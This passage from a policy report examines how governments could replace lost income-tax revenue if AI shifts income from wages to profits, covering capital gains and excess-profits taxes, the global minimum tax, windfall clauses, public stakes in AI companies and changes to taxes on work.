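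Capital gains are harder to tax because the owner chooses when to sell. Someone whose shares rise from £1 million to £10 million owes nothing until they sell, and in both the UK and the US the gain is never taxed if they die first, although the estate may owe inheritance tax. HMRC estimated in 2024 that raising the UK's higher rate by 10 percentage points would lose about £2 billion a year by the third year, mostly because people would put off selling. Arun Advani and colleagues at the Centre for the Analysis of Taxation estimated that higher rates would raise £14 billion if the government also taxed gains at death and on emigration, and exempted the normal return. In the United States, Senator Ron Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax would tax gains in traded shares each year, whether or not the owner sells.

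Even a well-designed capital gains tax on individuals misses most US equity income. More than 70 per cent of that income goes to pension accounts, endowments, foreigners and others who pay no individual US tax on it, according to research that Clausing cites. A tax on the company itself reaches this income.

An excess-profits tax charges a higher rate on profits above a set return on capital. Clausing's plan gains the $415 billion in the table by charging large companies more and small ones less, compared with a flat 27 per cent. But a company's size is a poor guide to how much of its profit is rent. A supermarket chain that makes £1 billion on £20 billion of capital earns only a 5 per cent return, while a software firm that makes £20 million on £10 million earns mostly rent.

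Revenue from excess-profits taxes is also hard to predict. In November 2022 the OBR expected the UK's levy on oil and gas profits to raise about £40 billion over six years. It raised only about £6 billion in the first two years, as energy prices fell. An excess-profits tax on AI would raise a lot if a few suppliers charged monopoly prices and almost nothing if competition pushed prices down to cost.

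Landowners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. UK land is worth roughly £7 trillion, so a 1 per cent tax would raise £70 billion at today's prices. But buyers would pay less for taxed land. If land earns 4 per cent a year, its price would fall by a fifth and the tax would raise £56 billion. Land prices around London also depend partly on professional salaries, so receipts could fall with those salaries unless the owners of AI companies bid prices up. The government would also need regular valuations, but England still bases council tax on 1991 property values.

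A wealth tax takes a larger share of ordinary returns than of high ones, the opposite of a tax on rent. At 2 per cent a year, it takes 40 per cent of a 5 per cent return but only 10 per cent of a 20 per cent return. However, it can tax rent before a company earns it. When investors expect an AI company to become very profitable, its share price rises immediately and its owners owe more wealth tax. The £24 billion estimate comes from the campaign group Tax Justice UK and depends heavily on how many rich people would leave the country.

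A proposed one-off tax in California would take 5 per cent of billionaires' wealth over five years. Research cited by Dynan and colleagues finds that these billionaires paid individual income tax equal to only 0.2 per cent of their wealth each year from 2023 to 2025. People can't avoid a one-off tax on existing wealth by saving less, but they may save less afterwards if they expect another.

### What doubling the US corporate rate would involve

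Price and Suresh say that doubling the US corporate tax rate would match it to taxes on labour. That would raise the rate from 21 to 42 per cent, compared with 35 per cent before the 2017 tax cut and 46 per cent in the early 1980s. Raising it to Clausing's top rate of 29.7 per cent would be about two-fifths of that increase.

Large companies pay less than the official corporate tax rate. A study of 342 of them, cited by Clausing, found an average effective rate of 14 per cent between 2018 and 2022, before Congress added further deductions in 2025. If doubling the official rate doubled the effective one, they would pay 28 per cent, close to the 27 per cent average federal rate on wages but far below the rate a well-paid lawyer pays on extra salary. To match the lawyer's rate, Congress would also have to remove some of the deductions.

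The Congressional Budget Office expects corporate tax to raise about 1.3 per cent of GDP over the coming decade, so doubling the rate would add at most another 1.3 per cent on currently expected profits. That is less than a tenth of what individual income and payroll taxes raise. The gain would be larger if income shifted from wages to profits.

If the aim is to match the tax on pay, a 42 per cent rate would also be too high for some shareholders. A rich American who received the remaining profit as dividends would owe another 23.8 per cent on them, for a total of about 56 per cent. The rate would match the tax on pay only for profits going to pension funds, foreigners and others who owe no second US tax.

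At the current US rate of 21 per cent, a company that moves $100 of profit to a country with a 15 per cent rate saves $6. At 42 per cent, it would save $27. Congress would therefore have to tax foreign profits more heavily. Clausing proposes taxing them at about 23 or 25 per cent in each country, depending on the company's size.

### How companies shift profits

Multinationals often shift profits by choosing which subsidiary owns their patents or software. Suppose an American AI company's UK subsidiary sells £100 million of services, spends £15 million on staff and offices, and pays an Irish subsidiary £80 million for the right to use the model. It reports £5 million of profit and pays £1.25 million in UK tax. If the whole £85 million margin counted as UK profit, it would pay £21.25 million. The law requires the subsidiaries to charge each other the price that unrelated companies would agree,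 but tax offices may have no comparable sale to check that price against.

In 2023, US multinationals reported more profit in Singapore, which has about 6 million people, than in China, India, Japan and South Korea combined. Profit per employee averaged $37,000 worldwide but about $8 million in typical low-tax places with little real business, such as the Cayman Islands. Clausing estimates that about 54 per cent of US multinationals' foreign income is in low-tax countries.

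Michel argues in *What the OECD Side-by-Side Deal Really Means for US Tax Sovereignty* that profit shifting has been shrinking since around 2017 and that profits in tax havens are only a low double-digit percentage of all US corporate profits. This is compatible with Clausing's percentage, which is a share of foreign profits only. Clausing also sees signs of less profit shifting in 2022 and 2023, which she links partly to the agreement on a global minimum tax.

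### The global minimum tax in late 2026

In 2021 more than 135 countries agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent in every country where they operate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, led the talks, and the tax is known as Pillar Two. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and has three parts:

1. The country where a subsidiary reports its profit can raise the tax there to 15 per cent.
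2. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect the difference.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it. This backstop is called the undertaxed profits rule.

Pillar Two calculates a company's tax rate separately for each country. Suppose a company earns £100 million in a country with a 28 per cent tax and £100 million in a haven with none. Its average rate is 14 per cent, so a 15 per cent minimum on the average, ignoring other adjustments, would add only £2 million in tax. Pillar Two requires £15 million on the haven profit. The US has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which uses the average across countries.

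The Trump administration rejected the agreement in 2025 and threatened countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the other governments agreed to a "side-by-side" arrangement that exempts US groups from the second and third rules from 1 January, as EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports. These groups still owe the domestic top-up taxes that dozens of countries now charge. So far only the United States qualifies for the exemption, though other countries can apply in 2027 and 2028, according to the FACT Coalition, which campaigns against tax avoidance.

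The exemption matters most for profits in low-tax countries without a domestic top-up tax. Clausing warns that other countries may weaken their own rules if their companies are at a disadvantage. The signatories will review the system in 2029.

Some low-tax countries are gaining revenue from the minimum tax. Ireland expects its domestic top-up to raise €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect windfalls, Speck notes in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026). If the AI company in the earlier example reported its £80 million as Irish profit, Ireland would collect £12 million. The UK, where the salaries disappeared, would gain only if the higher Irish tax persuaded the company to report more profit in Britain.

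### What a country without AI companies can tax

Most tax treaties allow a country to tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office or, in some cases, a server that it controls. Selling access to a model over the internet doesn't create one. A country that imports its AI can still tax:

- the higher profits of its own companies that save money by using AI
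- the profit that a foreign supplier's local subsidiary reports
- consumers' purchases, through VAT
- royalties and technical fees paid abroad, if the treaty allows it

Many treaties signed by developing countries allow a tax of 10 to 15 per cent on royalties, but the treaty between the UK and the United States sets the rate at zero. Payments for an ordinary AI subscription may not count as royalties. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that payments for standard software generally don't.

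The profits of domestic companies are the largest of these tax bases as long as foreign suppliers charge little for their AI.

Some governments also charge digital services taxes like the UK's, and Poland proposed one in early 2026. Clausing cites early evidence that customers bear much of the cost of these taxes. Pillar One, the other half of the 2021 agreement, would have moved part of the largest companies' above-normal profits to the countries where their customers are, and the OECD expected it to raise about $20 billion a year. The negotiations stalled. Countries have since asked the OECD to plan further work, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

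A destination-based cash-flow tax would go further. It taxes companies on their domestic sales, exempts their exports and doesn't let them deduct imports. A UK company that paid £20,000 for an American AI agent couldn't deduct the cost, so at a 25 per cent rate it would owe £5,000 more than it does now. Moving profits abroad would no longer reduce its UK tax. Brookings' *Corporate tax reform in the wake of the 2025 tax law* estimates that a US version with a 25 per cent rate would raise over $4.7 trillion in ten years, or $1.5 trillion without the border rules. Clausing worries that the tax could suddenly shock importing industries if exchange rates don't adjust smoothly, and that it could clash with other countries' tax systems. It might also break world trade rules, because companies could deduct domestic wages but not imports.

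### Whether higher taxes would cut investment and research

ITIF argues that taxing capital more would weaken American investment in AI while China spends heavily, and would reduce the research that companies fund from their profits. US semiconductor firms, for example, spend about 17.7 per cent of their revenue on research. The Cato Institute argues that workers bear part of any tax on capital, because lower investment holds down their wages.

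Taxes affect investment. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) estimates that the 2017 tax law raised corporate investment by about 11 per cent. But it estimates that workers gained less than $750 a year each, far below the $4,000 or more that the government had predicted. It also finds that letting firms deduct investment costs immediately encouraged more investment per dollar of lost revenue than cutting the tax rate. Earlier work by Zwick and James Mahon found that small firms responded almost twice as strongly to such deductions as large ones, which suggests that the biggest AI investors would react less than average.

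These findings support ITIF's objection more strongly against a tax on all profit than against a higher rate combined with expensing. Many countries already let companies deduct the cost of research staff, so a higher tax rate also increases the value of that deduction. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a proportional profits tax leaves automation unchanged, which is a drawback for slowing layoffs but an advantage for raising revenue. Penn Wharton's more cautious estimates of Clausing's plan assume that workers eventually bear a quarter of the cost.

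Even a tax on rent can discourage risky investment, because large profits at successful companies partly pay for the failures. Suppose a laboratory spends £100 million on a project with a one-in-ten chance of returning £1,050 million, an average return of 5 per cent. If the state takes 25 per cent of the profit from a success and gives nothing back after a failure, the average payoff drops to about £81 million, and the project is no longer worth funding. If the state also refunds a quarter of the losses, the average return stays at 5 per cent. Most countries don't pay such refunds in full and instead let companies deduct losses from later profits, which doesn't help a start-up that closes.

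Companies can also choose where to earn their rent. A mine has to stay where the ore is, but an AI company can put its next laboratory in the country where it would keep the most profit after tax. Expensing doesn't remove that incentive, because the company compares its total after-tax profit in each country, not just the return on the last pound it invests.

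## Windfall clauses and public ownership stakes

Because an AI company can choose where to earn its profits, some researchers would ask it to sign a windfall clause, a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a voluntary contract between an AI company and a "distributor", an independent body that would receive the money and spend it for the public good. The company would sign while such profits are still unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time.

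### How much a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the profit needed to trigger the clause rises as the world economy grows. Their illustrative payment schedule works like income tax bands.

| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
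| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The 1 per cent rate is about what a typical large American company already gives to charity. Small early payments would test the system and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

A company with profits of 2 per cent of world output would pay 1 per cent on the 0.9 percentage points in the second band and 20 per cent on the one percentage point in the third. The total is 0.209 per cent of world output, or about a tenth of its profit.

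The next table applies the schedule to an assumed world output of $120 trillion. The first row uses Apple's 2018 profit as a share of world output, about 0.06 per cent, and the third row uses ten times that share. The company with a $200 billion profit is hypothetical, and the last row multiplies its profit by ten.

| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
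| $72 billion | 0.06% | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $720 billion | 0.6% | $6 billion | 0.8% |
| $2 trillion | 1.7% | $171 billion | 8.5% |

In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco made enough profit to owe anything, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20 per cent band.

The payment also depends on how many companies share the profit. One company earning $12 trillion would owe about $2.2 trillion, while ten companies earning $1.2 trillion each would owe about $108 billion in total, about a twentieth as much.

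### Whether the promise would bind

Under US law, the clause would be an ordinary contract if the distributor did something in return, such as publicising the company's donations. Without that, O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to enforce it under the rules on promises to charities. In England, a company can make a one-sided promise binding by signing a deed. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online post about the clause in English law, is part of a planned series on seven common law jurisdictions that its author shelved in 2023.

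Shareholders could sue directors for giving away the company's money by signing a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost when it was signed. In their example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when it would owe $488 billion a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the expected cost today is about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015.

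That defence weakens as large profits become more likely. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of reaching the same profits in ten years' time, the cost calculated by the same method would be about $170 billion. Few directors could present that as normal corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to sign as their prospects improved, and called the project time-sensitive.

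Later managers couldn't cancel the contract alone, but they could ask the distributor to renegotiate it, so the distributor's independence matters. A promise written only into a company's own structure is easier to undo. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's cap on its first investors' returns, set at 100 times their investment, as a precedent for the clause. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the nonprofit that controls it received about 26 per cent of the shares.

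A windfall clause would deal with profit shifting better than corporation tax does, because it could cover the whole group's profit wherever its subsidiaries report it. A company also wouldn't gain much by selling its AI to one that hasn't signed, since the sale price would count as profit. But a company that spends most of its income on research would report little profit and owe little. Its founders could also leave and start another company without signing. Basing payments on market value would reduce the problem of low reported profit, but the company might then owe money in years when it made a loss.

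Rivals that don't sign a windfall clause could offer investors higher returns. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting new investors buy a class of shares with a prior claim on profits. They concede that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably puts its signatories at a disadvantage.

### What AI companies have promised

By late 2026, no large AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but does not commit the company to this or any of its other policy ideas. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* presents the fund as a way to share wealth when less of it comes from jobs.

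In private talks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea that leading AI companies should each give 5 per cent of their shares to a US public fund, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out". Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their own wealth to charity, but that personal pledge doesn't bind the company.

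### What a treasury would receive

A windfall clause would be a poor substitute for lost income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues assume the distributor would spend the money worldwide. If it shared the $171 billion in the table equally among everyone in the world, the UK, with about 0.8 per cent of the world's population, would get roughly £1.1 billion, but it would lose about £121 billion a year if its wage share halved. The clause would also not cover the profits of the banks and law firms that save on salaries by using AI.

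The payment might even reduce tax revenue in the company's home country. US companies can deduct charitable gifts of up to 10 per cent of their taxable income. If the $171 billion counted as such a gift, the company's federal tax bill would fall by more than $30 billion.

The clause does have one advantage for countries without AI companies, because a contract can send them money that their tax offices couldn't collect. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the distributor could pay governments if governments would spend the money better than charities. They don't intend the clause to replace taxation, and suggest that a well-designed, widely accepted global tax should take precedence over it.

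### Windfall taxes set by law

A statutory windfall tax charges every company in a country an extra rate on profit above a benchmark, and the money goes directly to the treasury. In 2022, for example, the EU told its members to charge fossil-fuel companies at least 33 per cent on any profit more than 20 per cent above their recent average. A company whose profit rose from its usual €1 billion to €3 billion would owe about €600 million.

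A windfall tax that uses past profits as its benchmark suits an established industry whose prices suddenly rise. An AI company that has made losses for years has no normal profit to compare with, so the tax would treat its first ordinary profits as a windfall. A benchmark based on invested capital, as in an excess-profits tax, would work better.

A government can also tax past gains. In 1997 the UK charged its privatised utilities a one-off tax on the difference between their sale price and a value based on their later profits, and spent the money on programmes to get unemployed people into work. Like a one-off wealth tax, it couldn't discourage investment that had already been made, but investors who expect another such tax may demand higher returns.

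Mining and oil companies can shift profits abroad even though the resources they extract can't move. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025), in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls*, find that multinationals in these industries report a third of their profits in countries where they extract nothing. They accept that windfall taxes can play a role, but only with strong rules against avoidance, which they advise tax offices to enforce most strictly when prices are rising. AI companies would probably find avoidance easier because they are less tied to one place.

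Windfall taxes tend to come late. Oil above $100 a barrel has prompted new proposals in Brazil, the EU, the United States and Australia, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Oil above US$100/bbl revives windfall tax debate across four continents*. The consultancy, which advises energy companies, warns that their design affects investment for years. The revenue is also uncertain, as the UK's levy on oil and gas showed.

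### How public funds work in Norway and Alaska

A government can also own part of the companies that gain from AI, for example through a sovereign wealth fund, which is a pool of investments that a state owns. Norway pays its oil revenue into such a fund, which was worth over $1 trillion by 2020. The fund invests only abroad, and the government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, about 3 per cent a year.

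Alaska has put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a permanent fund since the late 1970s and paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half to protect the budget, since money paid to households is not available for government spending.

In the newsletter article *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) criticizes the idea, arguing that AI companies are very different from the industries behind these funds. For example, Norway and Alaska already owned the oil and only had to save the proceeds, while a government that wants AI shares has to buy them, collect them as a tax or persuade companies to donate them.

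### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

The US government has already taken shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants it had promised. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the public could become partners in AI companies, which he said would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

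Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger plan, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The act would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports. A seven-person commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public. In a June 2026 survey, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half the shares, according to a later Fortune article.

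Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and to pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5 per cent dividend. That dividend would total $350 billion a year, enough to cover the payments. But the companies would have to pay the same dividend to their other shareholders, bringing the total to $700 billion, and young companies usually keep their cash to invest. If the fund sold shares to make the payments instead, it would shrink unless share prices rose. If households received all the money, none would be left to replace lost income tax.

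Some public bodies will gain from AI without any new law. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest US public pension plans were positioned to profit from Anthropic's stock market listing. Higher returns reduce what states have to pay into those plans.

### How a stake hedges against falling wages

A public fund hedges a state's budget if the fund's shares rise in value when revenue from salary taxes falls. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public stakes partly for this reason. If AI progress stalls, the fund earns modest returns and the state still collects salary taxes. If AI replaces workers, the fund's returns probably rise.

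Suppose again that a country taxes pay at 40 per cent and profit at 20 per cent. If £50 billion moves from pay to profit, the state loses £10 billion and shareholders keep £40 billion after tax. The state would need to own a quarter of the companies that gained to get its money back. In general, the stake that fully replaces the lost tax is

*stake* = (labour rate − capital rate) / (1 − capital rate)

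At the OBR's UK tax rates of 46 per cent on labour income and 27 per cent on profits, the state would need a stake of about 26 per cent to recover the revenue lost when income shifts from labour to profits. A 5 per cent stake would recover about a fifth of the loss. The state would need these stakes in every company that gained, including those that use AI, and the calculation assumes that it gets the shares for free.

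A government that has to buy shares takes a risk. Suppose a country with a £1,000 billion economy borrows £125 billion at 4 per cent to buy AI shares for a public fund, and draws 4 per cent of the fund's value each year. The shares could triple if AI replaces professionals, or halve if AI disappoints.

| Yearly effect on the budget | AI replaces professionals | AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | −£10 billion | No change |
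| Money drawn from the fund | +£15 billion | +£2.5 billion |
| Interest on the borrowing | −£5 billion | −£5 billion |
| Total | £0 | −£2.5 billion |

The fund works like insurance, with the £2.5 billion as the premium. The government would also hold assets worth £62.5 billion less than it had borrowed, a gap equal to 6.25 per cent of GDP.

### Price and risk

The example depends on the shares tripling, which will happen only if investors don't already expect AI to succeed. If today's prices already include the future profits, the government pays for them in advance and the hedge gives little protection. Dynan and colleagues mention a possible trigger that would start public purchases once capital's share of income passed a set level. By then share prices would probably have risen, so the purchases would come too late to be a useful hedge.

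Buying earlier means investing in private companies. Dynan and colleagues cite recent estimates that private firms held 19 per cent of US corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. Much of the new AI wealth has built up before companies list their shares. But investments in private companies are complicated to manage and can fail publicly.

Share prices are also volatile. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Within a week, the shares fell below their offer price (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026). By 4 December they were about 45 per cent above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026). The value of a 5 per cent stake would have fallen from about $87 billion to under $75 billion, then risen to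 about $108 billion, in little more than two weeks.

Public stakes in AI companies fail as a hedge against lost tax on pay if AI replaces workers but competition keeps AI prices low. Revenue from that tax would fall, and so would the AI companies' share prices, because the gains would go to their customers. A fund that owned shares across the whole stock market would do better, since it would also own shares in many of those customers.

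A public stake in AI companies suits some governments better than others. California's revenue already rises and falls with technology shares, so a fund holding AI shares would increase that risk. The UK collects little tax from American AI companies, so owning their shares would give it a claim on profits it doesn't tax.

Governments may also understate the risk. If forecasters expected shares to return 7 per cent while the government borrowed at 4 per cent, borrowing to buy £125 billion of them would appear to improve the budget by £3.75 billion a year. Dynan and colleagues warn that such forecasts could encourage spending that the government would regret if the returns fell short.

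### Politics and the law

O'Keefe and colleagues doubted in 2020 that a fund could easily buy large stakes. Boards can block a buyer by issuing discounted shares to the other shareholders, Alphabet's share structure prevents a takeover, and a fund that managed stakes in several competitors could break competition law. If the US government seized the shares, the owners could sue for compensation. Dynan and colleagues describe a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz to charge generative AI companies a one-off tax payable in shares, but the law would have to define an AI company.

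Dynan and colleagues see three possible advantages of public stakes over a higher profits tax. A later government would find it harder to give up a stake than to cut a tax rate, voters might see the income as earned, and companies have little reason to hide profits from their shareholders. The last argument is the strongest, because avoiding tax leaves a company with more to pay its owners, including the state. The first is less secure, since governments do sell their stakes, as the UK did with its BP shares between 1979 and 1987.

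A government that owns shares in AI companies also regulates them, a conflict of interest that Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A strict safety rule could reduce the value of the public's investment. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Non-voting shares would reduce the government's temptation to interfere, but they would give up the public control that Sanders wants. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes overlook their benefits for democracy.

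### Shares in individual accounts

Governments could give the shares to citizens instead of holding them, which Korinek and Lockwood discuss as Universal Basic Capital. Dynan and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, each person gets a claim on a public fund, can't sell it, and must later convert it into a pension. In the other, everyone receives index fund shares at adulthood and can sell them at any time, perhaps with a penalty for selling before old age. The first protects people from bad investments but gives them less control over their money.

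Individual accounts would raise less public revenue than a public fund, since the state would collect only the tax on what people withdrew or spent. They would also spread the gains evenly, while the losses would fall on particular professions. Sanders's $7 trillion would come to about $20,000 a person, or $1,000 a year at a 5 per cent return, and a laid-off programmer would get the same amount as a nurse whose job was safe.

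## Changing the taxes on work, and when to act

Most professionals will probably earn salaries for years, so governments also have to decide how to tax pay while its share of income is uncertain. Some economists would raise rates on people who still earn well. Others would cut payroll taxes to make workers cheaper for employers relative to software.

### Higher rates on high earners

Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, argue that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour, with rates that rise more steeply with pay. In task-based models like theirs, automation usually hurts the workers whose tasks machines take over and helps many of the others. A more progressive income tax moves some of the gain to the workers who lose.

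How far a government can go depends on how people respond. A standard formula gives the top tax rate that raises the most money:

*rate* = 1 / (1 + *a* × *e*)

Here *e* measures how strongly people cut their taxable income when they keep less of each extra pound, and *a* is lower when more of top pay goes to a few very high earners. If *a* is 1.7 and *e* is 0.4, the rate is about 60 per cent. With the same *e*, the rate rises to 62.5 per cent if AI concentrates pay and *a* falls to 1.5, or falls to about 56 per cent if AI reduces the number of best-paid jobs and *a* rises to 2.

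The UK is already close to these rates. On a top earner's last £100 of salary, the state collects £47 from the employee and £15 from the employer, which together make 54 per cent of the £115 the employer pays. HMRC estimates that adding one percentage point to the 45 per cent rate would raise only about £0.2 billion a year, against about £2 billion for the 40 per cent rate. Recovering the £27 billion that the UK might lose under the EU benchmark scenario would take more than 13 extra points on the 40 per cent rate.

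Any surcharge might also need to be temporary. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* calculates how heavily workers who gain from AI would have to be taxed to keep the pay of replaced workers at its old level. The rate starts at zero, rises as AI becomes more productive, and then falls.

Progressive taxes reduce output. In a 2019 version of their robot-tax paper, Rebelo and colleagues found that combining a more progressive US income tax with a robot tax would reduce inequality but substantially lower efficiency. In *AI, Automation and Taxation*, Waldenström (2024) warns that overly progressive taxes could weaken work incentives and growth.

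### How higher rates affect work

In July 2026, the Office for Budget Responsibility examined this trade-off by comparing a UK in which income tax thresholds rise with earnings until 2075-76 with one in which they rise only with prices. In the second case, income tax revenue grows from 12 to 18 per cent of GDP, and the average rate on taxable income is 31 per cent instead of 21. About two-thirds of taxpayers face a rate of 40 per cent or higher, compared with a quarter in the first case. From the late 2060s, this group includes full-time workers on the minimum wage.

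Those figures assume that nobody works less. The OBR then made a rough estimate of the response:

1. It had previously estimated that the threshold freeze since 2022 would reduce work by the equivalent of 130,000 average workers by 2028-29.
2. The change in thresholds in the long scenario is about four times as large.
3. The response grows roughly with the square of the tax change, so the OBR multiplied 130,000 by 16.

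The result is about 2 million fewer workers, which the OBR calls an illustration. The extra 6 per cent of GDP in revenue is more than the 3.8 per cent that the UK would lose if the wage share halved. But a smaller wage share would shrink the income subject to the higher tax, so the two changes together would leave much less revenue.

An employee already loses 62p of each extra pound earned between £100,000 and £125,140, because the tax-free allowance shrinks as income rises. Parents with young children can lose more than they gain from a pay rise that takes them past £100,000, because they lose help with childcare. David Miles of the OBR told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *OBR* (2026) session that removing the most damaging of such features could more than pay for itself. A government could therefore remove the 62% rate even if it raised other rates on high earners.

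### Making people cheaper to employ

The case for cutting payroll taxes starts from the claim that the tax system encourages firms to use machines instead of workers. The effective US tax rate is 25.5 per cent on labour and 5 per cent on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026).

Suppose a worker would do a task for $74.50 after tax, and hiring them would cost the employer $100. Software that uses $85 of resources to do the same task would cost the employer about $89 including tax. The employer would buy the software, even though the worker could do the task at a lower cost to the country.

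Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that moving from the US taxes of the 2010s to the best mix of labour and capital taxes would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. More modest reforms would raise employment by 1.14 to 1.96 per cent, and adding a tax on automation to them would improve efficiency further.

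Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, says the comparison of 25 per cent with 5 per cent has many methodological flaws. The 5 per cent figure looks sound for ordinary new equipment, since the Congressional Budget Office's figure is 6 per cent. It is too low for AI companies with large monopoly profits, which are taxed more heavily. The 25 per cent figure for labour may also overstate the burden, because some payroll taxes entitle workers to a pension.

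Progress's *Britain needs a new tax settlement for the age of AI* compares an average tax of 31.4 per cent on employing a person with 20 per cent VAT on an AI agent. Most firms reclaim that VAT, so the difference is larger than the article suggests. The article proposes higher VAT, corporation tax and capital gains tax to fund a tax credit for people in work.

Cutting employer national insurance would be expensive. Employers pay roughly two-thirds of all national insurance, or about £140 billion a year, so each percentage point of the 15 per cent rate raises a little over £9 billion.

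| Change to employer national insurance | Yearly cost before people respond | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the rate by 1 point | £9 billion | 0.3% |
| Cut the rate from 15% to 10% | £47 billion | 1.5% |
| Abolish it | £140 billion | 4.4% |
| Exempt workers aged 21 to 24 | About £6 billion | 0.2% |

The government would recover perhaps a third of the £47 billion. The OBR judges that employers pass most of the tax on to workers through lower real wages, so a cut would eventually raise wages, and the Treasury would tax the increase.

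For the same reason, a cut would protect few jobs in the long run. Lowering the rate to 10 per cent would at first save £7,250 on an employee earning £150,000. If three-quarters of that later went into higher pay, the employer would save only about £1,800, which would hardly matter if an AI agent could do the whole job for £20,000. The cut would matter more where the person and the software cost about the same.

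An exemption for young workers would target the fall in graduate hiring more directly. Employers already pay no national insurance on most earnings of under-21s. But much of the £6 billion would go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway.

Ending US payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15 per cent, according to Dynan and colleagues. But they warn that it would weaken the idea that workers earn their Social Security and Medicare benefits by paying for them, an idea that protects those programmes politically.

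### Acting early or waiting

A government can't know in advance whether AI will reduce revenue, so it may act too early or too late. The main argument for acting early is that tax reform is slow. The UK, for example, announced VAT in 1971 and introduced it in 1973. A government that starts after a wave of layoffs may have to raise taxes during a slump. Dynan and colleagues point to the "China shock", when many American factory workers lost their jobs because of competition from Chinese imports. Much of the policy debate came only after the damage had become entrenched. They add that capital owners may become powerful enough to block later reforms if they gain most of the income from AI.

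The OBR finds that acting early on the public finances costs much less than acting late. That finding mainly concerns pensions and health care, where the number of older people is fairly predictable, while the revenue loss from AI is not.

The case for waiting is that the revenue loss may never come. Revenue could rise, as in the Yale projections, and waiting lets a government respond to whatever problem appears. A tax on AI could also slow its adoption and the growth that would help the budget. *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (Choi and Connell, 2026) shows in a model that a tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI makes them more productive instead, and that a subsidy designed for AI that makes workers more productive does badly if AI replaces them.

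Suppose AI's annual cost to the UK builds up evenly to £27 billion over ten years. A government that waits borrows about £135 billion more, on which interest at 4 per cent is £5.4 billion a year. If it raises taxes by £27 billion at the start, and each extra £1 of tax costs the economy 25p in lost activity, the economy loses about £7 billion a year even if AI does no harm. Raising taxes early would leave the government with less debt, but waiting isn't obviously the worse choice when the loss is slow. Waiting is much riskier if firms cut professional jobs in a single recession.

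### What economists would do now

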